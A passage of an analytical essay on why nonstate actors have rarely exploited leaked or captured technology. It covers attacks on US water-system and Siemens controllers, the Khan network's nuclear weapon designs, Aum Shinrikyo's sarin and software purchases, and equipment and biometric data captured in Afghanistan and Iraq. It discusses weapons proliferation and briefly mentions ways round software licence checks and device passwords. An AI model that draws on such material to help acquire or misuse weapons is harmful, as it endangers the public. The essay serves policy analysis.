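Two further official warnings do not identify the attackers. On 1 August 2026, *Cyberattacks hit water facilities in seven states across the US* (Moon, 2026) reported an FBI alert about hacked water facilities. Water Online's *CISA Urges Water And Wastewater Systems Sector To Protect OT* quotes the cybersecurity agency CISA on a "significant increase" in the targeting of the sector's controllers. By 23 November, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *FBI Warns Hackers Target U.S. Water Supply Systems* (2026), the incidents had caused lost pressure and flooding in some places, and intruders had locked operators out by changing passwords and network addresses. The count was still "at least seven states", so the November report may describe the summer's attacks rather than a new wave.

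The agencies recommended disconnecting controllers from the public internet, using strong passwords and keeping the ability to run a plant by hand. Many water utilities are small and short of staff, and these struggle to keep up, according to a Pew study cited by Newsradio 600 KOGO. But operators can take all three measures without understanding anything as elaborate as Stuxnet.

The other warning concerns Siemens controllers, including the families that Stuxnet attacked. On 19 August, NSA (2026) and four other agencies reported that someone was studying American installations and developing ways to attack them, using AI-written scripts disguised as monitoring tools. Paganini (2026), in *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks*, notes that the advisory covers every generation of the controllers. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason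 University, describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

Tom's Hardware's *US authorities say Siemens controllers used for water and other infrastructure* attributes the Siemens activity to Iranian hackers. It appears to confuse the two advisories, since only the earlier one names Iran, according to Copia's comparison. The Siemens attackers could be working for a state or for themselves.

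### Why nobody copied the payload

Hardware coupling explains why nobody reused the payload unchanged. The code did nothing without the equipment at Natanz, so it could hurt only the plant's owner. Obsolescence explains less here than it did for the iPhone kits, because Stuxnet's methods for manipulating controllers relied mostly on normal features of the Siemens products rather than bugs. Langner found in 2013 that several of these methods still had no fix.

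An attacker who wanted to adapt the methods to a new target would need to understand the new plant and test the attack on similar equipment. This integration barrier, rather than hardware coupling, explains why nobody did so. Langner is right that the controllers are standard equipment, and AI tools that write controller scripts will make that part of the work easier. But two water plants with identical controllers can have different pumps, tanks and safety valves. The activists lack this knowledge of the plant, so they get as far as the control screen and then guess.

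Lack of motive is a good explanation for why most criminals don't attempt sabotage like Stuxnet. A gang that wants a ransom can lock a company's office computers, as the attackers did at Ireland's health service, without learning anything about its machinery. Lack of motive is a poor explanation for the pro-Russian groups, who say they want to damage infrastructure and sometimes manage it. Their behaviour suggests that breaking into a badly protected control screen serves their purposes well enough. It gives them a video to post within hours, so they have little reason to spend months on a more sophisticated attack.

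Some attacks may also have gone unreported. Antivirus companies failed to recognise the 2007 sample for six years, and Stuxnet made sabotage look like ordinary breakdowns, so another program of the same kind could be at work now. A hidden attack is more plausible from a government than from anyone else, because terrorists and activists usually want publicity and an extortionist has to tell at least the victim. A company might pay and keep quiet, but a string of such cases over sixteen years would probably have left some trace in court records, insurance claims or the work of security firms.

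## Weapon designs and engineering software: the Khan network and Aum Shinrikyo

Iran, the target of Stuxnet, had been a customer of a smuggling business led by Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who had helped Pakistan build its nuclear weapons. Many of Khan's partners were private businesspeople, and the files that circulated among them included nuclear weapon designs. Few files would be more dangerous to leak, but there is no public evidence that any nonstate actor has built anything from such designs.

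Unlike the Khan network, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo was a private group that wanted weapons for itself. It had enough money to buy technical software and enough science graduates to read stolen documents. Its members killed people with a nerve agent, but the software they bought seems to have contributed little or nothing to that.

### What the Khan network sold to Libya

The fullest record of Khan's business comes from Libya, which renounced its secret weapons programme in December 2003 and let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reconstructs the deals from interviews, shipping papers and payments.

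Khan first offered Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984. Libyan officials declined because they thought the country lacked the people and resources to use it. Around 1990 they bought design documents and some parts for an early centrifuge model, and later complained that the information was not worth the price. A UN embargo in 1992 held up the rest of the order. Much of the equipment stayed in Dubai, and Iranian scientists told the IAEA that they had received some of it.

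Libya tried again in 1995, and this time the network delivered machines. Twenty assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more arrived in 1997, but Libya did not successfully test one until 2000. It had started three cascades but finished none when it moved its equipment for security reasons in April 2002. Libya also ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a newer model. Large shipments of parts for these began arriving in December 2002, but they included no rotating parts, so Libya could not assemble a working machine from them.

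The know-how came from one source, and the intermediaries hired firms in other countries to make the equipment. The IAEA lists 13 countries from which goods came. The network also supplied a precision workshop so that Libya could support the centrifuges itself. Khan's partners were therefore trying to sell Libya the means to overcome the integration barrier, but after eight years Libya still had no enriched uranium.

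Libya had already found that documents alone were of little use. In the 1980s another intermediary supplied it with microfiches of designs for four nuclear facilities. Engineers who had worked on the designs told the IAEA they knew that the work was secret and that the plants had to suit a hot, dry climate, but did not know who the client was. The drawings were very detailed but lacked the most sensitive parts, and Libya said it never chose sites for the plants.

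In late 2001 or early 2002 the network also gave Libya documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) describes a nearly complete set of blueprints and manuals for a Chinese warhead of the 1960s, which China had passed to Pakistan. Albright, who runs a Washington institute that tracks nuclear programmes, thinks Khan used the design to tempt customers into buying the more expensive centrifuges. Libya said it never worked on a weapon, and the IAEA found no sign that it had. The IAEA also concluded that Libya could not have made the components.

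### The files on the Tinners' computers

Among Khan's partners were three Swiss engineers, Friedrich Tinner and his sons Marco and Urs. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted computer files from the family. They eventually found designs for nuclear weapons that were smaller and more sophisticated than the one Libya had plans for. Albright points out that Iran and North Korea, two of Khan's other customers, both needed a warhead small enough for their missiles.

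Switzerland has no nuclear weapons and nobody qualified to judge such files, so in 2006 it asked the IAEA for help. The IAEA told the Swiss to contact the United States or another of the five recognised nuclear powers. An IAEA official also told Pakistan's government about the designs. According to Albright, Pakistani officials were shocked to realise that the designs must have come from their own arsenal. Khan denied any connection with the plans in an interview with a Zurich newspaper, according to Swissinfo's *Pakistani nuclear expert denies supplying plans*.

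Albright's account relies partly on unnamed officials, but the IAEA's report, published three months later, supports its main point. Although the report does not mention the Tinners, it says that members of the network had access to a substantial amount of sensitive information about making a nuclear weapon, and that some of their documents were more up to date than a related one found in Iran.

The Tinners had also worked for the CIA, probably from 2003. They gave the agency information about the network and centrifuge parts that they had not yet sent to Libya. Albright believes they kept quiet about the weapon designs. If so, the CIA did not know what files the business held, even though it had informants inside.

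### Why digital copies alarmed the inspectors

The IAEA ended its assessment of Libya with a general warning that much of the network's sensitive information, including information about weapon design, was in electronic form, "enabling easier use and dissemination".

Inspectors can account for physical documents, at least roughly. They sealed Libya's weapon documents and moved them out of the country. When they examined the microfiches, they found gaps in the numbering of the storage boxes, which suggested that some boxes might be missing. Copying a digital file leaves no such clue, because the original is unchanged. Sending the file to one more customer costs nothing, and each recipient can send it on. The Jerusalem Post's story on the IAEA's findings referred to a potentially unlimited number of customers.

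There are reasons to think other copies of the Tinner files existed. Arms Control Today's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* mentions reports that investigators found the advanced design on computers linked to the network in Bangkok and several other cities. A senior IAEA official told Albright that others were bound to have received the designs, and asked how the authorities could recover them without knowing who had them. The Tinners refused to tell Swiss investigators where else they might have stored the designs. Nobody has published a list of the copies, and probably nobody could compile a complete one.

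### Switzerland destroys its copies, then finds more

On 14 November 2007 the Swiss government ordered the destruction of everything seized from the Tinners. The public learned of this in May 2008. According to Swissinfo, the minister Pascal Couchepin said that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow Switzerland to keep the plans, and that they might reach terrorists or an unauthorised state.

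*Affaire Tinner* (2009), a report by the parliamentary oversight committee Délégation des Commissions de gestion, calls the Federal Council's decision to destroy all the evidence disproportionate. It also criticises the government for not considering the danger until sixteen months after the justice ministry had learned of the plans. There had been no serious security alert in that time, and the government could have guarded the files better. The United States had suggested handing the plans to a country entitled to have nuclear weapons, on terms that would have kept them available to Swiss prosecutors, but the Federal Council never discussed this. The destroyed evidence included material unrelated to weapon design, because nobody had sorted the files in time.

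Fear of a leak may not have been the only motive. Arms Control Today notes that in 2007 the Federal Council also stopped an investigation into the family's work for the CIA, which Swiss law prohibits. Albright told Swissinfo that the Swiss had overreacted.

The destruction was also incomplete. At the end of 2008 federal prosecutors found copies in their own archive, including 58 pages about making nuclear weapons. The government wanted to shred these too. In 2009 cantonal police acting on a court order raided the offices of the federal criminal police and took a safe that held the key to the documents, according to DW. The government said the court's order had no effect. It eventually agreed to wait, and IAEA specialists helped it prepare substitute sheets that prosecutors could use in place of the 58 pages.

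The Conseil fédéral's *Après l'entrée en force des jugements Tinner* (2013) announced that officials had destroyed the last copies in the presence of IAEA staff, except for a few papers on uranium enrichment that went to the IAEA. The government could say only that no Tinner document covered by its orders remained in Switzerland. Establishing that took more than five years, even though it involved only one country and the government could rely on its own police and courts.

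### Why no private buyer is known to have built a weapon

A group with a nuclear weapon design still needs fissile material, which is harder to get. Libya had a state's money, a supplier willing to sell it almost everything, and 2,263 tonnes of imported uranium concentrate, yet it enriched none of it. A private group would have had to do the same work with fewer people and no territory to hide it in.

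The network also had little reason to look for private customers. It made its money on centrifuges and other equipment, and only a government would order 10,000 centrifuges. A terrorist group could have bought the weapon design alone, but the known sales suggest that Khan treated the design as an extra.

Albright's worry is still reasonable. He argues that the designs would make a weapon easier to build for anyone who obtained them, and they would matter most to someone who already had the nuclear material, perhaps by theft. Nobody has reported such a case, but a group that had the files and couldn't use them would have no reason to reveal it. The lack of reports is therefore much better evidence that no private group has built a weapon than that no private group has the designs.

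### Aum Shinrikyo goes shopping

Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the world was about to end and later decided to hasten the end. In June 1994 members killed seven people in the city of Matsumoto with the nerve agent sarin. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

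After the subway attack, US Senate investigators went through the records of the sect's New York office. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), the office was there to sell books and recruit members, but it sold fewer than 100 books a year and spent much of its effort buying technology.

In early 1995 the sect approached three American makers of molecular-modelling software, which chemists use to study a molecule on a screen before they make it in a laboratory:

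- Cache Scientific sold it a basic package for about $2,995. The company's whole contact with the buyer was a telephone call, an order and a shipment.
- Biosym agreed to sell it a computer for $47,000 and let it try the software for thirty days. After the attack the sect returned the computer without the disk drive that held the software. It sent the drive back later, and Biosym could not tell whether anyone had copied it.
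- Tripos grew suspicious early on because the buyer would not explain what the software was for, but it still installed every module it had, worth more than $507,000 in all. US law enforcement officers intercepted the drive in California on its way to Tokyo.

Experts told the Senate investigators that such programs could help the sect test designs for toxins. The head of Tripos was more doubtful, saying that people without extensive experience would struggle to use the software, that it was only a first step, and that it was far more sophisticated than the job required. The sect also seems not to have needed the software to make sarin, since it was doing so by 1994 and bought its first modelling program in January 1995.

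The investigators found that some deals fell through because sellers became suspicious, while others seem to have stopped only because of the subway attack. In 1993 Zygo, a maker of precision laser instruments, quoted about $103,000 for a measuring system, then became uneasy and contacted the export authorities, and the sale never happened. Hobart Laser Products spent two weeks in March 1995 trying to find out why the sect urgently wanted a laser welder costing about $450,000, which the company could not have built in time anyway. Other sellers were less cautious, and one shipped the sect sample gas masks without the required State Department licence.

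### Stolen documents and software written for the police

The sect also stole from Japanese industry. In November 1994 police arrested followers on suspicion of breaking into the electronics company NEC to get information on lasers. In December members broke into a Mitsubishi Heavy Industries factory in Hiroshima to steal technical documents on tanks and artillery. The sect built neither, and the police raids that began three months later left it no time to try.

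Aum Shinrikyo had a better chance of using plans for things its chemists already understood. The Jamestown Foundation's *Former Russian Security Chief Implicated in 1995 Tokyo Attack* reports that Yoshihiro Inoue, the sect's intelligence chief, testified in 1997 that Oleg Lobov, a former secretary of Russia's Security Council, had sold it blueprints for a nerve gas plant for about $79,000. Lobov had earlier admitted meeting the sect's leaders but denied helping them. Inoue was on trial for his own part in the sect's crimes, so he had an interest in spreading the blame.

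Aum also gained access to other organizations' software through its own computer businesses, which sold computers and, after the attack, wrote software for other companies. In 2000 Japanese police disclosed that firms run by members had worked for about 80 companies and ten government agencies, usually as subcontractors, so the final customer did not know who had written the code. One program tracked police vehicles, including unmarked ones, and the sect had obtained data on 115 of them. The government had unknowingly paid for software written by the sect, which therefore did not have to steal it. No sabotage through these programs has come to light, but the sect could have attempted it.

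### How far the money fell short

The sect spent heavily on producing sarin in bulk. Its plant, in a building called Satyan 7, was meant to make thousands of kilograms a year with first-rate equipment bought openly, according to *Aum Shinrikyo Once and Future Threat*. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *オウム真理教*, a study based on interviews with imprisoned members, concluded that the plant never reached factory production and that the sect made considerable amounts only in a laboratory. In the first edition, a year earlier, they had thought the plant's methods yielded a small quantity, but they withdrew this after further interviews.

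Japan's Ministry of Justice says the plant was nearly complete and that the sect put in raw materials and operated it to produce sarin. The two accounts are compatible if the sect started the plant but got nothing useful out of it. A charge of preparing murder would depend more on the attempt than on what the plant produced.

The biological programme failed more completely. Danzig and colleagues estimate that the sect produced about 450 tonnes of liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin, a powerful poison. Members sprayed it near two US naval bases, an airport and Japan's parliament, and nobody fell ill. A member who slipped into a production tank and nearly drowned did not fall ill either. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the head of the programme had studied viruses and lacked practical experience with bacteria. His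 production manager was a physicist.

The programme lacked tacit knowledge. When the study came out, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). This helps explain why the sect did better with chemicals, although it failed to get from the laboratory to the factory there too.

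The sect's organisation also hindered its weapons work. A small group of leaders did most of the key work, which kept it secret but excluded people with the right skills, and Asahara gave power and money to followers who were poor judges of the science. Policing was lax but still disrupted the sect. In 1990 police arrested three leaders over a land purchase, and the sect dismantled its weapons facilities because members expected a raid. After the Matsumoto attack it destroyed the truck it had used to release the sarin. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported the theory that, without a tested truck, the sect had to use a cruder method in Tokyo, where the sarin was also of poor quality. Chemical weapons experts told the investigators that tens of thousands of people could have died otherwise.

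Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, told the interviewers that the sect would have achieved mass production within a few years. This is an informed guess, since he saw the chemical work only intermittently, but it's a reason not to take too much comfort from the sect's failures. The sect had kept going through accidents, failed attacks and a year of trouble with its plant, and it stopped because the police arrested almost all its leaders.

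### Controlling the export of design software

American export rules restricted sales of the modelling software that Aum wanted, but only to countries such as China. Japan was an ally, so a buyer in Tokyo needed no special permission. The Senate investigators concluded that such rules do not affect a private group based in an unrestricted country.

Technical locks are a weak second line of defence. The Tripos software required a keyword and was set to expire after thirty days. The investigators noted that a user could easily have bypassed the keyword, and could have avoided the time limit by turning back the computer's clock. Criminals also got round the licence check in Cobalt Strike. Someone with a pirated copy of a simulation program never deals with a seller who might become suspicious, but also loses the seller's updates and support, which matter more for a complicated engineering package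 than for a simple tool.

When the authorities catch someone selling restricted engineering software, the buyer tends to be a state institution. In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of software for designing computer chips, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million in penalties. The US Justice Department said the company had sold its tools to China's National University of Defense Technology under a customer name that hid the university's identity. The United States had restricted exports to the university in 2015 because it believed the university's supercomputers supported simulations of nuclear explosions. The sales continued until 2021, and the penalty came four years later, long after the university's engineers had learned to use the tools.

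The buyer there was a military institution. In the Williams case of 2025 and 2026 it was a Russian broker, and prosecutors relied on trade secret law rather than export law. Libya's purchases were also made by a government. This pattern may partly reflect where investigators look. Export rules name countries and listed organisations, so a company that breaks them must have dealt with one of these. A private group that buys the same program through an ordinary shop in an allied country breaks no export rule and so appears in no case.

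Governments also change export rules for reasons that have little to do with who might misuse the software. In May 2025 the United States told the main suppliers of chip-design software that they needed a licence to sell to China, then dropped the requirement in early July as part of a trade agreement. A six-week restriction may put pressure on a foreign government, but it does little to stop anyone who already has a copy from using it.

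## Captured military equipment in Iraq and Afghanistan

An armed group that defeats an army can take the army's equipment, along with any software installed in it, without having to find a seller or break into a building as Khan's customers and Aum Shinrikyo did. The two largest recent cases are Islamic State's advance through Iraq in 2014 and the Taliban's victory in Afghanistan in 2021.

### How much the Taliban took

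The United States gave the Afghan government's forces $18.6 billion of equipment between 2005 and August 2021. A Pentagon report to Congress estimated that $7.12 billion of it was still in the country when the last American troops left, according to CNN's *US left behind $7 billion of military equipment in Afghanistan* (2022). American forces had removed or destroyed nearly all of their own equipment.

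The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction audited American spending in the country. Its 2023 report, *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed*, reproduces the Pentagon's list of the equipment left behind.

| Category | Quantity left | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicles | 43,139 | $4.13 billion |
| Aircraft | 78 | $923 million |
| Weapons | 316,260 | $512 million |
| Ground munitions | about 1.5 million | $48 million |
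| Air-to-ground munitions | 9,524 | $6.5 million |
| Radios, night-vision, biometric and bomb-disposal equipment | nearly all that was supplied | about $1.5 billion, by subtraction |

The last figure matches what the United States had paid for all the equipment of those kinds it ever supplied. The Pentagon therefore seems to have counted these items at their purchase price, whether or not they still worked. American troops had disabled the 78 aircraft at Kabul airport before they left. The $7.12 billion is a fair estimate of what the equipment cost, but it overstates what the Taliban gained.

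The Pentagon had "low confidence" in its inventory data, partly because the server that held the inventory crashed in early 2021. A Taliban official told Al Jazeera that the group had taken more than 300,000 light arms, 26,000 heavy weapons and about 61,000 vehicles. The light arms figure is close to the Pentagon's figure for all weapons, but the vehicle figure is about 40 per cent higher than the Pentagon's. The Taliban may have included vehicles that did not come from the United States.

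### What Islamic State took in 2014

There is no comparable public inventory for Iraq. Islamic State captured Mosul in June 2014, and a year later Iraq's prime minister, Haider al-Abadi, said the army had lost about 2,300 Humvees there. A full count would have been difficult even with access to the bases. SIGAR notes that the United States spent at least $2.8 billion on equipment for Iraqi forces between 2003 and 2007, and that congressional auditors found the Pentagon could not fully account for it.

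Islamic State packed some of the captured Humvees with explosives and used them as car bombs. The armour protected the driver from gunfire until the vehicle reached its target. Maintenance hardly mattered because each vehicle had to run only once. The group also reportedly flew captured Syrian jets, but it needed former Iraqi air force pilots to do so.

Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined about 40,000 weapons and pieces of ammunition recovered from Islamic State between 2014 and 2017. *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017) reports that about 90 per cent came from China, Russia and eastern Europe. The findings fit the common view that the group first armed itself by capturing Iraqi and Syrian government stocks. But the organisation also found that Islamic State had acquired weapons that the United States and Saudi Arabia bought for Syrian opposition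 forces, in one case within two months of the weapon leaving the factory.

The military command that equipped those Syrian groups could not account for $715.8 million of weapons, ammunition, vehicles and other equipment, according to a Pentagon inspector general's report that SIGAR cites. The missing records make it hard to rule out that Islamic State got the equipment, but they do not prove that it did.

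### Rifles, goggles and vehicles

Taliban soldiers started using American rifles and pick-up trucks immediately. SIGAR describes special units with M4 rifles, advanced gunsights and helmets fitted with mounts for night-vision goggles. A mount doesn't prove that the soldier has the goggles, but the United States had supplied 17,400 helmet-worn devices, and nearly all of them were still in the country. The goggles need little beyond batteries, and a fighter can learn to use them quickly.

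Many officials expected the armoured vehicles not to last as long. The Washington Times (2022) quotes the Pentagon's inspector general as saying that Afghan forces had relied heavily on American contractors to maintain aircraft and ground vehicles, whose long-term use would be limited without this help. But in September 2026, five years after the takeover, Taliban forces were still patrolling Kabul in American armoured vehicles, according to CBS News' *25 years after Sept. 11 attacks, Taliban rules Afghanistan again* (2026).

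Nobody has published a count of how many vehicles still run. The inspector general could be right about most of them and the Taliban could still have enough for patrols in the capital, because they started with more than 40,000 vehicles, including 12,000 Humvees, and could strip several for parts to keep one running.

Small arms also spread beyond the Taliban. SIGAR cites a New York Times report that Afghan gun dealers were selling American pistols, rifles, grenades and night-vision goggles. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn cites the Washington Post's finding that dozens of American weapons had turned up with militants in Pakistan.

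The BBC reported a much larger figure, citing unnamed sources who said that half a million weapons had been lost, sold or smuggled to militant groups. *Guess who is walking around with those US weapons?* (Canto, 2026) quotes the report. The same sources said the Taliban told a UN committee that at least half of their equipment was unaccounted for. The Taliban had started with about a million items, including older weapons from earlier wars and equipment other than weapons. Local commanders may still hold some of the missing items without having recorded them, so half a million is probably too high for the number that reached other groups.

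### Aircraft without their contractors

SIGAR warned the Pentagon in January 2021 that the Afghan air force could not survive without American help, according to PBS's *Watchdog warned of Afghan air force collapse ahead of U.S. pullout*. Planners did not expect it to be self-sufficient before 2030. American trainers judged that Afghan crews could maintain the Russian-made Mi-17 transport helicopter without contractors, and could do some of the work on the A-29 attack plane and the C-208, a light transport. Contractors did all the maintenance on the Black Hawk helicopter and the C-130 transport plane.

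The contractors' departure in May and June 2021 hurt the Afghan government first. Oryx (2022), a website that catalogues military equipment from photographs and videos, cites a report that the air force's readiness had fallen to 30 per cent of its earlier level by June. But Pentagon records cited in SIGAR's final report (2025) list 131 of 162 aircraft as usable on 31 July. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the records may count as usable some aircraft that mechanics had not inspected recently.

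The Taliban took over only part of this fleet. In August, Afghan pilots flew 64 aircraft to Uzbekistan and Tajikistan. Another 127 aircraft meant for the Afghan forces were already abroad, for repair, in storage or still with their manufacturers, and the United States took them back. These included ten Mi-17s at workshops in Ukraine, Bulgaria and Slovakia, so Afghanistan's dependence on foreign maintenance also kept some aircraft from the Taliban.

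The American team that disabled the aircraft at Kabul airport had about 100 soldiers. They were not allowed to use explosives, so they used sledgehammers and similar tools. Their leader said they found 73 aircraft, but the Pentagon counted 78.

### How many still flew

Estimates of the Taliban's working aircraft come from the Taliban themselves and from analysts who study photographs and videos.

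| Date | Source | Aircraft able to fly |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Mitzer and Oliemans | about 24, including 4 Black Hawks |
| January 2022 | Taliban inventory | 41 of 81 |
| June 2022 | Taliban defence ministry | more than 50 |
| November 2022 | Oryx | roughly 40 or more, including at least 6 Black Hawks |
| May 2023 | An analyst quoted by RFE/RL | about 50 |

Mitzer and Oliemans (2021), who made the first count, expected the Black Hawks to last only a short time under the Taliban, as had the analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses. More than a year after the takeover, Oryx counted at least six in use, although many people had expected them to fly for only a few months. One had crashed in Kabul that September.

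This is partly because many of the people who knew the aircraft stayed. The Taliban's air force commander and former Afghan air force personnel said that about 4,300 members of the old air force, including 33 pilots, had joined the new one. SIGAR notes that this would be roughly half of the old force. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) reported that the pilots needed jobs and considered the Taliban the most reliable employer.

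The Taliban took spare parts from other aircraft. Soon after their victory they collected wrecks and carried some by road to Kandahar and Kabul. Mitzer and Oliemans saw eighteen grounded Black Hawks in a row in television footage from late 2021, and thought that any beyond repair could supply parts for years. This supply is limited because most of the aircraft will wear out the same components, and it ends once the donor aircraft have been stripped.

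The Taliban also flew much less than the Afghan air force had, mainly to carry people and cargo, to train and to take part in parades, so their helicopters wore out more slowly. An army that needed air support every day would have used up its parts much sooner, roughly as the Afghan government did. The two A-29 attack planes at Mazar-e Sharif appeared undamaged, but by 2022 Oryx had found no sign that either had flown since the takeover.

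The difficulty of maintenance was therefore only a partial barrier. It reduced a working air force to a few dozen aircraft of uncertain safety, but the Taliban could still use even the type that their mechanics had supposedly been unable to maintain.

### An earlier Taliban air force

Oryx also points out that the Taliban ran an air force in the 1990s, when they were one faction in a civil war. They started using Mi-8 and Mi-17 helicopters soon after the movement emerged in 1994, and flew MiG-21 fighters a year later. The country had roughly eight to ten separate air forces at the time.

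All available sources agree that the Taliban relied on Afghans who had changed sides. The Soviet Union had trained thousands of pilots and mechanics to support the communist government. After that government fell in 1992, these men were available to anyone who would employ them. Rumours of foreign mercenaries remain unsubstantiated.

The Taliban's use of aircraft in the 1990s is better evidence about nonstate actors than their use since 2021, because in the 1990s they began flying before they took Kabul or governed most of the country. They had trained people and airfields where they could work undisturbed, both of which Islamic State mostly lacked in 2014. In the 1990s and again after 2021, the Taliban acquired the tacit knowledge of a defeated air force by hiring its staff.

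### The record since 2023

The 2023 estimate of about 50 is the most recent public count, but the Taliban have continued to announce repairs. Zona Militar, a defence news site, cited reports in June 2025 that they had restored several Black Hawks the Americans had disabled, and at least one was seen flying. A Mi-17 crashed into a mountain in September 2025. In October, the Taliban's defence ministry said that engineers had returned two other Mi-17s and one MD-530 attack helicopter to service, according to Militarnyi's *Taliban Restored Mi-17 and MD-530 Helicopters* (2025).

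Outsiders are now less able to check such claims. The DIA began winding down its tracking of captured American equipment in June 2025, after moving on to other priorities, and no longer follows how the Taliban or other armed groups use it, according to the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Enduring Sentinel and Other U.S. Government Activities Related to Afghanistan* (2026).

Pakistan may have destroyed some of the aircraft. On 1 March 2026, during fighting with Afghanistan, it bombed the former American base at Bagram. DW cites reports and satellite images indicating that the strike destroyed a hangar and two warehouses, while the Taliban said that the base was undamaged. Pakistani security sources told Dawn that an Afghan defence ministry report listed Black Hawks, a Hercules transport plane and a Tucano attack plane among the losses. Nobody has confirmed that document, and Pakistan had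 reason to exaggerate. The Lead Inspector General says only that Pakistani strikes on Afghan bases destroyed equipment suspected to be American.

### Biometric devices

Captured biometric equipment was dangerous because of the data it stored or could be used to access. The American military collected fingerprints, iris images and photographs of Afghans on a huge scale to achieve what it called "identity dominance". SIGAR says troops were encouraged to record anyone living in an area of operations, and everyone who worked on a base, won a contract or received military training. Where possible, they also recorded each person's home, job and tribe.

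The United States also supplied the Afghan forces with 1,244 biometric identification systems, worth $41 million. The Taliban could use such equipment in two ways, depending on where the records are stored.

A handheld reader scans a person's fingers, eyes and face and compares them with records in its own memory. It works without a connection but can identify only people whose records it holds. To search the complete American database, which held millions of records, the reader had to exchange data with distant servers. Switching on a captured reader would not by itself give someone access to those servers.

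The records on a single device can still do harm. In December 2022 The New York Times reported that members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had bought several of these biometric readers on eBay. One reader, which was last used near Kandahar in 2012, had a memory card holding names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, mostly from Afghanistan and Iraq. The club said that the data were unencrypted and that a well-known standard password opened the device. Anyone who found a similar reader in an abandoned base could have accessed its data in the same way, though the Taliban had no part in this sale.

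The Afghan government's databases may have been a greater risk than the readers because the servers were in the country. They included the Afghan Automated Biometric Identification System and the register behind the national electronic identity card. An American spokesperson said that the United States had taken steps to keep sensitive data from the Taliban and that the data were not at risk. That assurance covers only the American systems and doesn't establish what happened to the Afghan ones.

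SIGAR received reports that the Taliban had tried to summon former government employees to get access to servers containing biometric data. It is unclear whether anyone had wiped the servers first. The attempt suggests that the Taliban had the servers but needed the people who ran them, as they did with the helicopters.

There is less evidence that the Taliban used such data to find people. In 2016 Afghan media reported that Taliban fighters near Kunduz had stopped buses and checked passengers' fingerprints with a biometric device, looking for members of the security forces. If the reports are right, the Taliban had a working reader with useful records five years before they took power. The reports do not establish where the records came from.

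Killings of former soldiers and police have continued since the takeover. The UN mission counted 14 between October and December 2025. But neither SIGAR nor the Lead Inspector General connects any killing with captured biometric data. In many towns the Taliban could ask neighbours who had served, or look through paper files, so a connection would be hard to prove.

An American-funded payroll system might also have helped the Taliban, since it listed the personnel of the defence and interior ministries, but it was an unreliable guide to who had served. SIGAR found 7,100 duplicate identity numbers in it, and Afghanistan's former finance minister estimated that only 40,000 to 50,000 troops were available when the official total was about 300,000. Connecting the system to the biometric database would have exposed many of the invented soldiers, but this had not been done.

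### The Predator video, 2009

In December 2009 The Wall Street Journal reported that Shia militants in Iraq, whom American officials described as backed by Iran, had been recording live video from Predator drones without capturing the aircraft. American troops first found the recordings in late 2008 on the laptop of a captured fighter. They found more on other laptops in July 2009 and concluded that the militants were intercepting video regularly.

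The militants used SkyGrabber, a Russian program that sold for about $26. When someone downloads a film through a satellite internet service, the satellite sends the data to a wide area on the ground, and any dish in that area can pick it up. SkyGrabber picks out the files in these signals and saves them. The drones' video also travelled by satellite, unencrypted, so the program could save it too. The militants needed a computer, a satellite dish and a receiver, but no leaked military software or skill in breaking codes.

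The video let them see what the Americans were watching. A viewer who recognised a street or farm from above could warn the people there or move weapons elsewhere. Many recordings would have been of little use, because somebody had to identify the place and pass on a warning in time.

The militants did not gain control of the aircraft. SkyGrabber can only receive signals, and a pilot's commands travel in the other direction, from the ground station to the drone. Taking over a Predator would have required a transmitter, knowledge of the command signals and a way past any protection on that link. American officials said they had no evidence that militants had controlled a drone or interfered with a flight.

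The military had known since the Bosnian war of the 1990s that the video could be intercepted. According to the Journal, officials had assumed that local enemies would not know how. They overestimated the integration barrier, because a company had already written a program that did the difficult part for people who wanted free films. Adding encryption to an existing system would also have taken time and money, and could have made it harder to share the video with troops. Wired reported in October 2012 that at most half of the Predator and Reaper fleet was fully encrypted.

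### Locks, missing parts and captured software

Encryption with a strong password would also have kept the records on the biometric readers secret from most people who found one. Unlike destroying equipment with sledgehammers, this protection works even if nobody is present when the equipment is lost. But armies leave out passwords and encryption to make equipment quick to use in the field and easy to share with allies.

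Any fighter can load and fire a rifle, but the Taliban could use a guided bomb only with an aircraft that could release it and a crew who could direct it. The Pentagon said that the aircraft able to deliver precision munitions were out of action or destroyed, and that most of the munitions left behind were unguided.

There is no public report that the Taliban, Islamic State or any other armed group extracted software from captured equipment and used it elsewhere. The Taliban flew the helicopters with their original software in place. They had no need to copy the code, which would have been useless in another type of machine. Oryx links to a video purportedly showing the Taliban testing a captured ScanEagle surveillance drone, which they would also have been using as its makers intended.

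The experts SIGAR cites worried mainly about foreign governments getting the equipment. Jonathan Schroden, an analyst, thought optical and communications equipment on certain aircraft could interest them. Josh Lospinoso, who had spent a decade testing the army's technology for weaknesses, called the abandoned hardware "a playground" for developing cyberattacks. Governments have laboratories to take the equipment apart and might buy it from the Taliban, so a leak through an armed group could help a state more than the group.

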